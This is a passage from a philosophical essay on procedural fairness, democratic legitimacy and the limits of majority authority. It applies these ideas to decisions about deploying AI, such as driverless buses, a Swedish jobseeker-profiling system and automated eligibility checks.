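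De Fine Licht proposes that a committee consider which model to prefer, how to balance accuracy across groups and when a person should review a recommendation. These examples don't include whether to use a model at all. Elimination tests only compare the options they are given, so if every available system is unacceptable, the least bad one will still pass. An agency should therefore always include the option of deploying nothing.

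### Two ways of being fair to groups

The case for a vote is stronger when the agency has to decide what counts as treating groups fairly. Among jobseekers who turned out to need support, the Swedish system correctly identified 87% of those with disabilities and 62% of those without. Among jobseekers who found work, it wrongly classified about 79% of those with disabilities as needing support, compared with about 28% of those without.

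Making these error rates equal can leave recommendations less reliable for one group than for another. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 80 people in the first and 40 in the second need support. In both groups, a tool recommends support for 75% of those who need it and 25% of those who don't. In the first group it recommends support for 65 people, of whom 60 need it. In the second it recommends support for 45, of whom 30 need it. A recommendation is therefore right 92% of the time in the first group and 67% of the time in the second. To make recommendations equally reliable, the agency would have to let the error rates differ.

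When need differs between groups and predictions are imperfect, no model can satisfy every standard of this kind at once, so an agency cannot remove the conflict by technical means. Reasonable people can prefer different standards, and a vote after proper deliberation seems a good way to choose between them. But a vote would not justify every disparity. Berman and colleagues think the differences they found may be incompatible with Swedish discrimination law.

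### How much of the method is procedural?

Although de Fine Licht appeals to pure procedural justice, much of his method depends on standards that voting does not create. Analysts remove options before deliberation starts, and if they remove the best one, a fair vote on the rest does not correct the mistake. Somebody must also judge which reasons all parties could accept. He wants agencies to record which core values are "not subject to compromise", and a committee that compromised one would be making a mistake even if it deliberated fairly.

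This last requirement causes a problem in his own example, where the conflicting values are legality, democracy and efficiency, all of which he treats as core values of the Swedish state. If the agency is not allowed to compromise any of them, it may be unable to choose. It would make more sense to set a minimum for each value and allow trade-offs above it. For instance, the agency might require that everyone it turns away receive a reason they could use in an appeal, and then weigh further gains in clarity against accuracy.

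On that reading, the method is a version of Rawls's quasi-pure procedural justice, in which a vote decides among options that already meet an independent standard. Incommensurability does not justify a larger role for the vote, because even if the council cannot rank cameras A and C, both are plainly better than a camera that detects nobody.

A proceduralist could try to make the method purely procedural by letting the committee vote on the core values as well. But the committee would then need to decide which reasons are relevant to that vote, which raises the same problem. It is better to accept that the method is partly substantive. The committee would still have plenty to decide among the acceptable options. De Fine Licht himself leaves it to future work to establish when procedural fairness can substitute for agreement about values.

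### A fair hearing on a minor question

Even a well-run procedure may leave out the most important question. In *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, the legal scholar Zalnieriute argues that this happens routinely with AI. She uses "procedural fetishism" to mean an excessive focus on safeguards such as transparency and due process, together with the assumption that they can keep power in check. She grants that safeguards help make automated decisions more accurate and fair, but objects that companies and states use them to draw attention away from larger matters, such as the dominance of American technology companies and the underpaid labour and mined resources on which AI depends.

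She thinks this works partly because procedures look neutral. Courts dealing with mass surveillance, she says, have added safeguards instead of confronting the harder questions of whether the surveillance is necessary and proportionate. It also works because people's sense of justice depends heavily on how an institution reaches a decision. On her account, Facebook created its Oversight Board largely to look as if it was doing the right thing, whether or not its policies changed.

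Something similar could happen in Sweden. A committee could spend a year improving explanation letters and the rules for overriding the network, while the budget and the volume goal still determined how many people got help. Clearer letters would do little for jobseekers who missed out because of the volume goal.

The best reply is that this complaint is about who sets the agenda, and that a genuinely inclusive procedure would let jobseekers add the budget to it. Zalnieriute also proposes substantive remedies, including an international treaty on data privacy, outright prohibitions, and breaking up and taxing AI companies. People disagree about all of these, so somebody would have to decide on them, presumably by a fair procedure. Her examples do not show that governments would have imposed real limits if they had been unable to offer safeguards instead.

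This reply defends procedures, but not an agency that answers a large objection by pointing to a fair hearing on a small one. If the committee had authority only over explanation letters, its hearings give a jobseeker no reason to drop her objection to the volume goal.

### Treating different people alike

In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) respond to injustice by requiring more of procedures. They start from the widely accepted idea that a just procedure must treat like cases alike, and point out that what this requires depends on which similarities matter.

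Their example is a lender whose software accurately predicts whether applicants will repay a mortgage. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her career because she could not find affordable childcare. Two others, a couple, live in a district where lenders used to refuse loans on racial grounds and schools are still underfunded. A fourth applicant poses the same credit risk but has not suffered similar disadvantages. The software treats all four the same. This seems consistent if only credit risk matters, but Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think the reasons for the risk matter too. They conclude that a procedure is itself unjust, and likely to produce unjust results, if it ignores structural injustice, meaning the way institutions and social practices systematically disadvantage some groups.

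Hiding applicants' race from the software does not solve the problem, because other information can serve as a substitute. Even a neighbourhood's average temperature can, since districts where lenders once refused loans tend to be hotter, with more pavement and fewer trees. Hiding race also makes it harder for the people in charge to see how much past injustice has affected the results.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach write about algorithms but expect their argument to apply to other procedures. Suppose the bus council had counted how many wheelchair users travel at night and found very few. If the city's stations have no lifts, the count may be low because of past exclusion and be a poor measure of how many people would like to travel. On their view, a council that gave this figure the same weight as any other passenger count would have used an unjust procedure, even if it had listened carefully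 to the passenger.

Perhaps the cause of a disadvantage should not always matter. Two Swedish jobseekers might have equally poor prospects, one because employers discriminate against her and the other because his industry has collapsed. An agency whose job is to help people into work could reasonably offer them the same support.

One way a proceduralist can respond is to build the point into her account of a fair procedure. De Fine Licht partly does this when he says that testimony from an oppressed group may lead people to give its needs more weight. But somebody then has to judge which disadvantages are unjust, so the test of a fair procedure becomes partly substantive.

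Or she can say that the council followed a fair procedure but misjudged the evidence. This seems the better reply in the bus case. If every procedure that overlooked some structural injustice were unfair, hardly any real decision would count as fairly made, and the losing side could almost always demand a new hearing. The passenger needs the council to interpret the figures correctly, and she can demand that while accepting that its hearings were fair.

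The reply fails if the injustice affected the hearings themselves, for example if councillors discounted what the passenger said because she was disabled.

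## Legitimacy and why a mistaken decision can still bind

The council can defend its bus rule without proving that the rule is right. It can say that the decision was its to make and that residents should go along with it even if the decision was mistaken. This is often a good defense, but it establishes less than councils sometimes think.

### Three claims about the vote

Someone who calls the council's decision legitimate may mean that the council had the right to make it, that people ought to comply with it, or that it was correct. It is easy to infer one of these claims from another, but most of these inferences are mistaken.

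A body with the right to decide can still decide wrongly. Rawls remarks that none of the traditional conceptions of justice has held that whatever the majority wills is right. Being correct also does not give anyone the right to decide, which is why the council could not set conditions for the national agency's motorway, however good those conditions were.

People may also have to comply with a mistaken decision. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, the philosopher David Estlund gives the example of a university that assigns classrooms by seniority when it should go by what each course needs. A junior lecturer may reasonably think this unjust, but that does not immediately entitle her to take over a professor's room.

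It is more controversial to claim that a right to decide creates a duty to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* describes the view that an authority may be permitted to issue commands that citizens have no obligation to obey. Suppose the council bans cars from the bus lanes all night and fines drivers who ignore the ban. On this view, the council may be entitled to fine someone who used an empty lane at five in the morning, after the last bus, even if he did nothing morally wrong. Others think that legitimacy always brings some obligation. Either way, showing that the council had the right to impose the ban is not enough, without further argument, to show that drivers must obey it.

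The engineer might instead infer that a mistaken decision cannot be legitimate. Estlund calls this a correctness theory. Under it, everyone who thought the council had chosen wrongly would also deny that its rule was binding. Estlund does not think this alone refutes the theory, because those people might be wrong about their obligations. We would not revise our account of legitimacy to satisfy a man who rejected every law because he insisted on being king. But Estlund is troubled that many of the people who disagree are conscientious. The engineer read the test records carefully and reached a different figure, and the council needs a reason for her to comply that does not depend on her being wrong.

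### A reason that would survive a different vote

The council needs a content-independent reason, one that comes from who made the decision or how they made it. One test is whether the reason would still apply if the vote had gone the other way. If the council had voted to keep staff on every bus, a manager who thought attendants a waste of money would have had the same reason to hire them as the dispatcher now has to release the buses. Saving £2 million fails this test because it would be no reason to comply with a rule that saved nothing.

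Content-independence is not enough for legitimacy. A robber with a gun also gives people a reason to do almost whatever he says. A legitimate council is supposed to give people a reason to comply even when they could get away with refusing.

Such a reason can be outweighed. Langvatn (2016), in *Legitimate, but unjust. Just, but illegitimate*, interprets Rawls as holding that people are obliged, as citizens, to accept a legitimate law, and that this obligation may conflict with the duties of their other roles. The dispatcher is a citizen, but he is also the person who sends passengers out at night. He could decide that his duty to them matters more and still accept that the vote gave him some reason to release the buses.

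### How unjust can a legitimate law be?

Rawls discussed the meaning of "legitimacy" most directly in "Reply to Habermas" (1995), which also appears in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (2005). He calls legitimacy a weaker idea than justice. Langvatn collects his remarks and finds that he requires two things of a legitimate law. The people who made it must have held office and legislated according to established rules, and both the procedure and the result must be sufficiently just.

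A law can therefore be legitimate even if it is unjust, as long as the injustice is not too great. The council's ideal conditions for the motorway would be just but illegitimate. A grossly unjust law would also be illegitimate, even if the council followed every rule in making it. On this account, the reason to comply is only partly independent of the law's content.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls explains why anyone should comply with a law that is legitimate but unjust. He starts from a duty to support just institutions, which he thinks everyone has whether or not they agreed to it. Any democratic constitution needs some form of voting, and majorities will make mistakes through ignorance, poor judgement or self-interest. No workable procedure would always decide in one person's favour, and having no procedure would be worse. So people who support a just constitution must accept the risk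 of suffering from one another's mistakes. Rawls also thinks they have a "duty of civility" not to treat every fault in their institutions as an excuse not to comply.

The duty has limits. Simmons (2010) points out in *Disobedience and Its Objects* that Rawls was writing about societies that are already nearly just. Even in such societies, Rawls says, the burden of injustice should fall more or less evenly on different groups in the long run, and no unjust policy should weigh too heavily in any particular case. The duty also doesn't require anyone to accept the denial of basic liberties.

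The engineer has little reason to complain about an uneven burden, since she lost one argument about injury estimates and may well win the next. The passenger could have a stronger complaint if the city had already built stations without lifts, closed its door-to-door minibus service and stopped requiring taxi firms to keep accessible cars. Each decision might have been tolerable on its own, but all of them would have burdened the same few people. Rawls says that the duty to comply is "problematic" for permanent minorities that have suffered injustice for many years, but he does not specify how many votes a minority must lose before this applies.

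This vagueness is a weakness. Langvatn notes that *A Theory of Justice* ties legitimacy to closeness to an ideal but does not explain how close is close enough. The ideal itself was fairly definite, because Rawls's own principles of justice defined it. He later decided that it was unrealistic to expect the citizens of a free society to agree on those principles. In his last writings, on Langvatn's reading, he made legitimacy depend on public reasoning among people with different reasonable conceptions of justice. That seems more realistic, but it makes the threshold harder to apply, because the passenger and the councillors may now disagree about what perfect justice would look like as well as about how far the bus rule falls short of it.

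The passenger might sensibly think both that the council had the right to make the rule and that the rule treats her unjustly. Requiring legitimate laws to be just would avoid the problem, but she would then have to give up one of these views. According to Sleat (2015), in *Justice and Legitimacy in Contemporary Liberal Thought*, contemporary liberals have often denied, implicitly or explicitly, that there is any meaningful distinction between justice and legitimacy.

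### Habermas's objection to Rawls

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks Rawls leaves too little for citizens to decide. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains the disagreement. Rawls uses moral reasoning to establish principles of justice that determine citizens' basic rights and guarantee them a social minimum. Habermas believes this is inconsistent with popular sovereignty. He thinks a democratic process has to establish a legitimate order, without substantive principles of justice in the background.

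Habermas held that a law is legitimate if the people subject to it could agree to it in a free and inclusive discussion. Such a discussion requires rights to speak and take part, which a majority cannot simply vote away, so a vote cannot make just any law legitimate. The sociologist Max Weber had held that people could accept power as legitimate because those in power used it in a legally correct form. Habermas replied that law never loses its connection with morality, even when a legislature makes it.

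The passenger could ask whether residents who met as equals, and had to answer one another's arguments, would have agreed to a night service that she cannot use. Estlund points out that an imagined discussion like this is a standard independent of the actual procedure, since the council's hearings may have fallen short of it.

Rawls answered that, apart from special cases such as gambling, the justice of a procedure depends on the justice of its likely outcomes. He also thought that Habermas's conditions for a proper discussion were themselves substantive. Rawls seems right on this point because, as Cohen argued against Hampshire, people need some agreement about substance before they can agree on a fair procedure. But Habermas is right to worry about who decides the substance. A philosopher may have an excellent argument for step-free transport, but the city's residents must still be able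 to examine and reject it.

### The councillor who lost the vote

Two councillors voted against the buses. One of them continues to think that the buses should carry staff, but she also accepts the result. In 1962 the British philosopher Richard Wollheim argued that there is something paradoxical about her position. She seems to believe all of the following:

1. The buses should carry staff.
2. The city should do whatever the majority of the council chooses.
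3. The majority chose to run the buses without staff.
4. So the buses should run without staff.

The second and third beliefs commit her to the fourth, which contradicts the first. *A Resolution of Wollheim's Paradox* quotes Wollheim asking how a citizen who thinks one policy best can accept the "democratic machine's" choice of another.

She could give up the first belief. Perhaps she wanted staff on the buses only if most councillors agreed. González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, compares this with someone sharing food in a restaurant who votes for whatever dish her friends seem likely to choose. That works if her friends know what they want, but if they all vote by guessing what the others will choose, there is no majority opinion to follow. This also does not describe the councillor, who knew she would lose and still voted against the buses.

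Or she could give up the second belief and accept majority decisions only when they are right or when the downsides of resisting them would be too great. The philosopher Richard Arneson defends a view like this. He holds that if you happen to have the power to put the correct policy into effect, you should, even if not everyone affected would agree. Suppose the clerk gives the councillor the final text to check, and the councillor could insert a line requiring attendants without anybody noticing. If she accepted Arneson's view and was sure she was right, she ought to insert it. Most people would say she had cheated her colleagues, even if they agreed with her about the attendants.

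People can defend an elected government's right to decide without supporting its decisions. González-Ricoy gives an example from Cairo after the Egyptian army deposed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in July 2013. One demonstrator said that the protests were about the coup and the polls and had nothing to do with Morsi or the Muslim Brotherhood.

The most convincing solution is that the councillor is answering two questions. *Wollheim's paradox of democracy* (1967), a short reply to Wollheim, suggested this, and Jeremy Waldron later developed it. When she says that the buses should carry staff, she is giving her opinion about the best policy, and when she says that they should run without staff, she is saying what the city should do given that the councillors disagree about the best policy. These answers don't contradict each other, so she can instruct officials to carry out the decision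 and still make a speech against it. Rawls similarly writes that citizens submit their conduct to democratic authority but "do not submit their judgment to it".

This shows that her beliefs are consistent, but not that she is right to accept the vote. González-Ricoy observes that the same paradox would arise for someone who accepted the Pope's decisions or the result of a lottery. So she needs a reason to accept majority decisions in particular, and he discusses three.

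The first reason is that reasonable people disagree about what is just and still have to act together. But they may also disagree about how to decide, then about whether to settle that by a vote, and so on. His other two reasons do not depend on disagreement in the same way. One is that imposing a policy on citizens for their own good would be paternalistic. The other is that a democratic community has a right to make its own mistakes, because people shape a shared life partly by making choices together.

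These last reasons answer some objections better than others. If most residents wanted to waste £2 million on empty buses, the councillor would have some reason to let them. But she would not be acting paternalistically towards the majority if she overruled it to protect the passenger, because the passenger is the one who would suffer from the mistake. González-Ricoy accepts that a serious enough wrong can override the right, and he restricts his argument to decisions that affect only members of the community. His argument therefore doesn't cover the night buses, which also carry commuters from the next town who had no vote.

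### Why not toss a coin?

Estlund asks why the council should vote at all if what matters is that its procedure is fair, since tossing a coin between two options would be at least as fair. Yet if the council had decided about the attendants by tossing a coin, few people would think the result gave the dispatcher much reason to comply. Estlund concludes that fairness by itself adds little to the authority of a vote.

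Estlund thinks we expect a vote after a discussion to respond to good reasons, and so to have a better chance of being right than a random choice. Suppose the council held the same hearings, listed every option that still had a supporter and then chose one at random. Everyone would have had an equal chance to speak, and no option would suffer from being unpopular. If that still seems like a bad way to run a bus service, the hearings can't be the only reason we prefer a vote.

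Another possible explanation for preferring a vote to a coin flip is that a vote usually gives more people what they think best, which one might value without believing that the majority is likely to be right. I think this is a good but limited reply to Estlund. The coin example shows that something besides fairness matters, but not that it has to be accuracy. The reply works better for the choice between cheaper fares and longer hours than for the injury estimate, because if the estimate is wrong, people can be hit by buses however many voters accepted it.

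Estlund's own theory is epistemic proceduralism ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). It holds that a decision is legitimate, even if it is wrong, when the procedure was fair and all reasonable people could accept that the procedure was the best available for finding the right answer and better than choosing at random.

For example, suppose the council faces ten questions like the one about staffing, each with two options, and its procedure would pick the better option seven times. A coin toss would pick it five times on average. A correctness theory implies that the three mistaken decisions are not binding, although the councillors would disagree about which three were mistaken. On Estlund's theory, all ten can be binding, within limits, because the same procedure produced them.

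He contrasts this with Rousseau, who thought a citizen on the losing side should conclude that she had been mistaken about the general will. Estlund thinks this asks too much of her. He imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on it, and supposes you accept that 999 of the statements are true. You draw the statement that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund believes you could consistently grant that the statement is almost certainly true and still not accept it as your own judgement.

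That is debatable, since one could say anyone who thinks a statement 99.9% likely to be true already believes it. But Estlund adds that the same attitude apparently makes no sense for factual judgements. In the bus case, the dispatcher may be able to keep believing that unstaffed buses are wrong however well the council usually decides, but the engineer has less freedom. If an independent panel with a good record had checked her calculations and still arrived at three injuries a year, she would have some reason to doubt her figure of six, because of what the panel knew about buses and not because the council had the right to decide.

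The theory also requires some evidence that the council does better than chance. Estlund looks for it in the conditions of the discussion, such as whether everyone may take part, whether participants consider what is just rather than what suits them, and whether they judge an argument without regard to who makes it. If the councillors had ignored the passenger because she was disabled, they would have wronged her and also made themselves less likely to get the answer right. Estlund does not want to rank citizens by wisdom, because people would reasonably dispute any ranking. He also does not rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, a mathematical result about large groups of voters, because its assumptions may not hold.

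Estlund's theory leads him to consider a procedure he calls "Queen for a Day", in which a randomly chosen voter makes each decision. If the council had drawn one of its eleven members by lot to decide, the unstaffed buses would have had a 9 in 11 chance of going ahead. Estlund knows of no strong moral argument against this odd-looking procedure and says he would recommend it if it performed better than voting.

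The weakest part of the theory is the step from "better than chance" to "binding". Estlund admits that he knows of no widely accepted moral principle that implies the obligation, and he argues by analogy instead. We already think that people should abide by a fair procedure when only their interests are at stake. When there is a right answer, the natural counterpart is a fair procedure with some tendency to find it. The analogy is plausible if the council is right seven times in ten, but if it were right only 51 times in 100, it is much less clear why the engineer should comply with its decision just because no better procedure was available.

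### Simmons's doubts

The American philosopher A. John Simmons denies that any of this creates a general duty to obey. *Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons, 1999) separates whether a state is worth having from whether it has a right to impose duties on a particular person. Good procedures help to show that a state is worth having, but its right to impose duties depends on its history with that person, above all on whether the person consented. Since few people have ever really consented to their government, Simmons concludes that most have no general duty to obey it.

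Rawls would reply that the duty to support just institutions does not require consent. But the world has many just institutions, and the dispatcher does not have to follow the rules of a well-run council in another country. The natural answer is that he has to support the institution that applies to him, but a sceptic will ask why one he never agreed to applies to him, in the relevant sense, just because he lives there. Greenawalt, in *The Natural Duty to Obey the Law*, examines the versions of the natural duty that Rawls and four other philosophers defended, and questions whether it extends to unjust laws or to laws that few other people follow.

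Simmons's view is less anarchic in practice than it sounds. The dispatcher would still have reasons not to sabotage the buses, because he might injure someone and people need to get home. He may also owe something to his employer under his contract. Simmons would deny only that the council's vote gave the dispatcher a further reason. Simmons's disagreement with Rawls and Estlund therefore matters most when breaking a rule would harm nobody, as with the driver in the empty bus lane. Such cases may be common, so the disagreement is not trivial, but none of the three bus objectors is in that position.

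### When a company makes the rule

Rawls, Habermas and Estlund wrote about political communities, but many deployment rules come from companies. The firm that supplies the driving software might forbid customers to use it in snow. The bus company might introduce an AI system that decides which staff work at night. This raises the question of whether these decisions are legitimate in the same sense as the council's.

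Langvatn, explaining Rawls's view, says there is little need to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate decisions when cooperation is entirely voluntary and nobody can enforce the decisions. Rawls thought citizenship was quite unlike membership in a voluntary association, because citizens cannot simply leave and the state can coerce them. Many dealings with companies are somewhere in between.

The software supplier's right to set its rule comes mainly from owning the software, just as a shopkeeper may decide what to stock. If the bus company signed a contract that excluded driving in snow, it also has a content-independent reason to comply, because it promised. It should keep to the restriction even if the supplier is being too cautious. The supplier may have a better claim to compliance than the council does, at least by Simmons's standards, because the bus company actually consented.

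Consent counts for more when the party giving it had alternatives. A bus company that chose among five suppliers and negotiated its terms consented more freely than one that had to accept the only supplier's terms. The dispatcher agreed to follow his employer's reasonable instructions when he took the job, and the unfairness of a shift system would not immediately entitle him to ignore it, any more than the lecturer may take the professor's classroom. But if there is no other work in the city for someone with his skills, the fact that he stayed is weak evidence that he accepts the system.

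Companies have the least authority over people who never agreed to anything, such as pedestrians who share the road with the buses. The arguments for majority rule do little to justify that authority. González-Ricoy assumes that citizens' views count equally and that the decision affects only members of the community. A company's directors do not give pedestrians a vote, and their freedom to make their own mistakes does not extend to mistakes that harm pedestrians. Estlund's argument is also hard to apply here. He denies that knowing better is enough to entitle anyone to rule, so an expert safety board would not gain authority merely by being right far more often than a city council.

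A company could still hold hearings, publish its reasons and let outsiders appeal. It should often do so, since it would learn from them and treat people with more respect. But if the directors could ignore the hearings whenever they liked, and the people affected could neither remove the directors nor overturn the rule, consulting those people would not give the company a right to decide for them.

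## What a fair procedure cannot authorise

Suppose the council holds another round of careful hearings and then votes 9 to 2 that nobody who campaigned against the driverless buses may speak at next year's hearings. The campaigners had their say on this proposal too, and the council answered them in writing and heard their appeals. Hardly anyone would tell them to respect the result. Yet Rawls and Estlund both thought that people should comply with many decisions they rightly consider mistaken, so we need to explain why this one is different. The explanation must also be narrow enough that the losing side can't use it after every vote.

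### Why an equal say has limits

In *The Constitution of Equality*, the philosopher Thomas Christiano (2008) traces both the authority of democratic decisions and the limits on that authority to a principle he calls public equality. It requires a society to treat people as equals in a way that they can see for themselves. Christiano argues that this is necessary because people disagree about justice, and their views about it tend to favour their own interests. Even a council that sincerely tried to treat everyone as an equal would be relying on its own biased idea of what that involves.

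According to Christiano's *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), a society treats people publicly as equals by giving each of them an equal say when they disagree about which laws to have. When they disagree about how to live, it does so by protecting their privacy and their freedom of conscience, expression and association. It must also guarantee everyone an economic minimum.

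This explains why the engineer should accept a vote that she considers mistaken. If she overrode it, her neighbours could all see that she was treating her judgement as worth more than theirs. It also explains why the campaigners need not accept the vote against them. The council's authority came from giving everyone an equal say, and it has used that authority to take some people's say away. Christiano thinks people likewise need not accept any decision that clearly violates the core of democratic or liberal rights.

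Only the offending decision loses its authority, so the campaigners would still have to pay their bus fares. They might even have practical reasons to obey the ban. Ten (2011) explains in *The Limits of Democratic Authority* that Christiano's theory allows for such reasons, for example where disobedience would weaken the legal system as a whole.

### No authority, or too little?

The political theorist Corey Brettschneider thinks Christiano goes too far in saying that such a decision has no authority at all. He would say that a democratic vote always carries some weight, though a bad enough result can outweigh it. Otherwise, he worries, democracy would be valuable only as a way to protect people's rights.

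Christiano replies that something can be valuable in itself and still lose its value in certain conditions. Pleasure might be like this, if a sadist's pleasure in someone's pain has no value. He also gives a counterexample in which a legislature bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If a democratic decision always carried weight, it is hard to see how one person's lost vote could outweigh it, but the ban clearly should be overturned.

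The example is less decisive than it looks. One ballot almost never changes a result, so the main harm is that the legislature has publicly marked one citizen as less than the others, and Brettschneider could give that great weight. In practice the two views often agree. Under both, the campaigners may turn up and speak, though under Brettschneider's they might also owe the council something for defying a democratic vote, such as a willingness to accept a fine.

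### What public equality does for the passenger

Christiano's theory helps the passenger less. He limits public equality to democratic rights, liberal rights and an economic minimum, because he thinks anything more would be too controversial for people to recognise as equal treatment. That limit excludes a seat on the night bus. He says even a major injustice leaves democratic authority intact if it falls short of public inequality, so the bus rule could be seriously unjust to the passenger and still bind her.

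She might do better by arguing that she belongs to a persistent minority, a sizeable group that never or almost never gets its way in votes. Its members can vote but have no real way to affect the law, so Christiano thinks their position does violate public equality. He suggests giving them partial self-government or strong rights to be consulted. The clearest cases are indigenous peoples in some societies. Wheelchair users fit less well, because on schools or taxes they are as divided as everybody else and are often in the majority. But they may have lost every vote on transport for twenty years, and it is not obvious why winning on school funding should make up for that.

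Ten thinks persistent minorities cause trouble for Christiano's whole theory. Christiano wanted the authority of a vote not to depend on how just its results are, unless they create public inequality. But for persistent minorities he adds a minimum standard for outcomes, under which a group suffers injustice if its interests fall below some threshold. Ten asks why the same standard shouldn't protect other groups. Migrants might suffer more than a persistent minority, and so might prisoners serving excessive sentences because voters believe myths about crime. He raises a similar doubt about the economic minimum. If poverty weakens a government's authority because poor people cannot use their rights, a bad education might weaken it too. Each addition makes the theory depend more on outcomes.

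Christiano can answer that a persistent minority's complaint is about its lack of influence, and that bad laws are a symptom of this. This seems right, and it suggests that the passenger should talk less about the ramp and more about how often in twenty years the council did anything wheelchair users had asked for. If it never did, she had no influence on its decisions, even though she was heard at the hearings.

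### Reasons that other people can accept

Cohen (1996), in *Procedure and Substance in Deliberative Democracy*, defends similar limits on different grounds. He sees democracy as a way for equals to justify laws to one another and then vote. On this view, basic liberties are among the conditions of fair deliberation, so a decision that violates them fails by democratic standards.

This is easy to see for free speech, because people cannot deliberate without it. Freedom of worship is a harder case, since a council could debate bus timetables well in a city that allowed only one religion. Cohen answers that deliberation requires reasons that others can accept as equals with commitments of their own, and that the majority behind the Sunday worship law in his example has no such reason to give the believers it overrides.

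Suppose the cameras on the buses often fail to detect passengers with covered faces, and the council responds by banning face coverings on board. Christiano would ask whether the ban clearly violates the core of freedom of conscience. Cohen would ask what the council could say to a woman who believes that she must cover her face. The expense of better cameras is a poor reason to give her, but she might accept the danger of the doors closing on her as a reason, at least until the supplier fixes the fault. Cohen's test takes more account of the circumstances, but it leaves more to argue about, because people will disagree about which reasons she ought to accept.

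### Waldron's objection

Somebody has to apply these limits. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Jeremy Waldron (2006) argues from this fact against strong judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply legislation or strike it down because it violates individual rights. He assumes a society whose legislature and courts both work reasonably well, and where most people care about rights but disagree in good faith about what rights there are.

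People disagree about central cases of rights as well as borderline ones. Two people who both cherish free speech may differ over whether the law may restrict racist speech, while agreeing that this is a central question about free speech. Writing rights down doesn't settle such disputes. In Waldron's view, people can agree on a bill of rights largely because its bland wording leaves out what they disagree about.

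Imagine the city's charter guarantees "equal access to public services". The passenger says the bus rule violates this guarantee, while the councillors say a van she can book satisfies it. She goes to court and wins by three judges to two. The judges settled the disagreement by majority vote, as the council did, but residents could have voted the councillors out, and nobody elected the judges. Waldron says that settling such disagreements in court disenfranchises ordinary citizens.

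Waldron also sees no reason to suppose that judges protect rights better, since courts tend to get distracted by precedents and texts. The three judges might have written forty pages about what "access" meant in an earlier case about libraries, and very little about what a city owes someone who cannot board a bus alone. He points out that in the 1960s the British Parliament held serious debates on abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty, and reached liberal results on all three. American courts, by contrast, struck down some 170 labour laws in the decades around 1900.

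The judges voted too, so the passenger would be mistaken to reply that rights are too important to put to a vote. If Waldron's assumptions hold, he has a strong argument about who should make the final decision.

### The limit and its enforcement

A limit can exist even if no one has enforced it. Suppose the bus route crosses an old bridge. Engineers disagree about how much weight it can carry, so the city appoints an inspector to make the final decision. Her appointment settles who may close the bridge, but it doesn't change how much the bridge can carry, and she can get this wrong. Similarly, a court might uphold the vote to silence the campaigners, but the council would still have exceeded its authority.

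Waldron does not dispute this. He writes that disagreement about rights is "perfectly compatible with there being a truth of the matter". The truth about rights is hard to find out because, unlike with a bridge, nothing will ever collapse to show who was right. But the same difficulty applies to the claim that majorities have a right to rule.

Waldron's own argument also relies on a limit. He objects to judicial review partly because it violates political equality, and he assumes a society that constantly reviews its elections and legislature out of the same concern for equality. If the majority in that society took the vote away from a minority, his argument would give the minority no reason to accept the decision. Limits on what a vote can authorise need a further procedure to settle disagreements about them, but so does voting itself, since people disagree about who should vote and how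 large a majority should be. If such disagreement ruled out the limits, it would rule out voting too.

However, the comparison with the bridge supports objectors less than they may want. The passenger can lose in court and still say that the council had no right to make the rule, but that does not give her the inspector's authority. Votes would settle very little if everyone who thought a rule crossed a limit could treat it as void.

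Christiano's restriction to publicly clear violations helps with this problem. It works well for the campaigners, because anyone can see that the council has taken away their say. It is harder to apply to police cameras that scan faces in the street, which some people regard as a violation of privacy and others as a reasonable way to find violent offenders. If Waldron is right that people disagree even about central cases, many disputes over AI will be like this, and under Christiano's theory most of them will be settled by a vote.

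### Who should apply the limits?

Christiano accepts part of Waldron's case. He thinks that a court's power to strike down laws is justified only by its results. The court must reliably block laws that violate public equality and reliably let others through, and he is not sure that American courts do both. He also doubts that giving power to an even smaller minority generally protects a minority from the majority. He cites evidence that robust democracies protect basic rights much better than authoritarian states do.

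Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, argues that courts can be useful even if they are no better than legislatures at judging rights. He would let either one block a law that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights.

Suppose 20 out of 100 proposed rules would violate somebody's rights. The city council mistakenly passes 5 of these, along with 72 of the 80 harmless ones. A court then reviews everything the council has passed. The court is a worse judge than the council, missing two in five violations and striking down one in eight harmless rules. It still stops 3 of the 5 violations, but it also strikes down 9 harmless rules.

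Whether this is a good exchange depends on what the rules are. It probably is if the court prevents the council from silencing its critics. It is less clearly good if the 9 lost rules would have provided transport for people who cannot get home at night. The figures also depend on the court's mistakes being unrelated to the council's. Waldron expects judges to resemble other high-status and well-educated people. If neither the judges nor the councillors take night buses, both groups may overlook the need for them.

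Under a weaker kind of review, a court can say that a law violates rights, but the legislature keeps the last word. Rosalind Dixon defends this kind of review in response to Waldron. She argues from the results it tends to produce and accepts that her case depends on how courts and legislatures have behaved in a given country. Weaker review would suit the passenger's dispute quite well. A court would explain why it thought the van fell short of equal access, and the councillors would have to vote again in public after reading its reasons. But it would be nearly useless to the campaigners, because the councillors who silenced them could confirm the ban. Dixon allows that stronger review may be appropriate where democracy is working badly.

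Many disputes over AI fall outside Waldron's argument. He objects to courts overriding an elected legislature, but leaves out of his argument their power to keep officials within the law, which he says almost everyone accepts. Police forces, benefits agencies and hospital boards usually make deployment rules under powers given by a legislature, and so do many city councils. A court that stops them from exceeding those powers is upholding the legislature's decision. But if the legislation is old or vague, as it often is for new technology, the judges may have to decide for themselves what it allows. Waldron admits that he has more to say about such cases.

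### Deployments that weaken the next vote

A council can make people's votes count for less without taking away anyone's right to vote. Suppose it provides a door-to-door van for anyone who cannot board a bus alone, and buys a machine-learning system to decide who qualifies. The system, trained on past applications, rejects an applicant because most people with similar records turned out not to need the van.

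This refusal rests on facts about other people, although the council's rule was about what she can do. If nobody can tell which parts of her record mattered, neither she nor the councillors can check whether the system is following the rule. The office that runs the van has no right to decide for itself who should get it, since its job is to carry out the elected council's decision. If nobody can see whether it is doing that, residents have lost part of what Christiano thinks gave that decision its authority.

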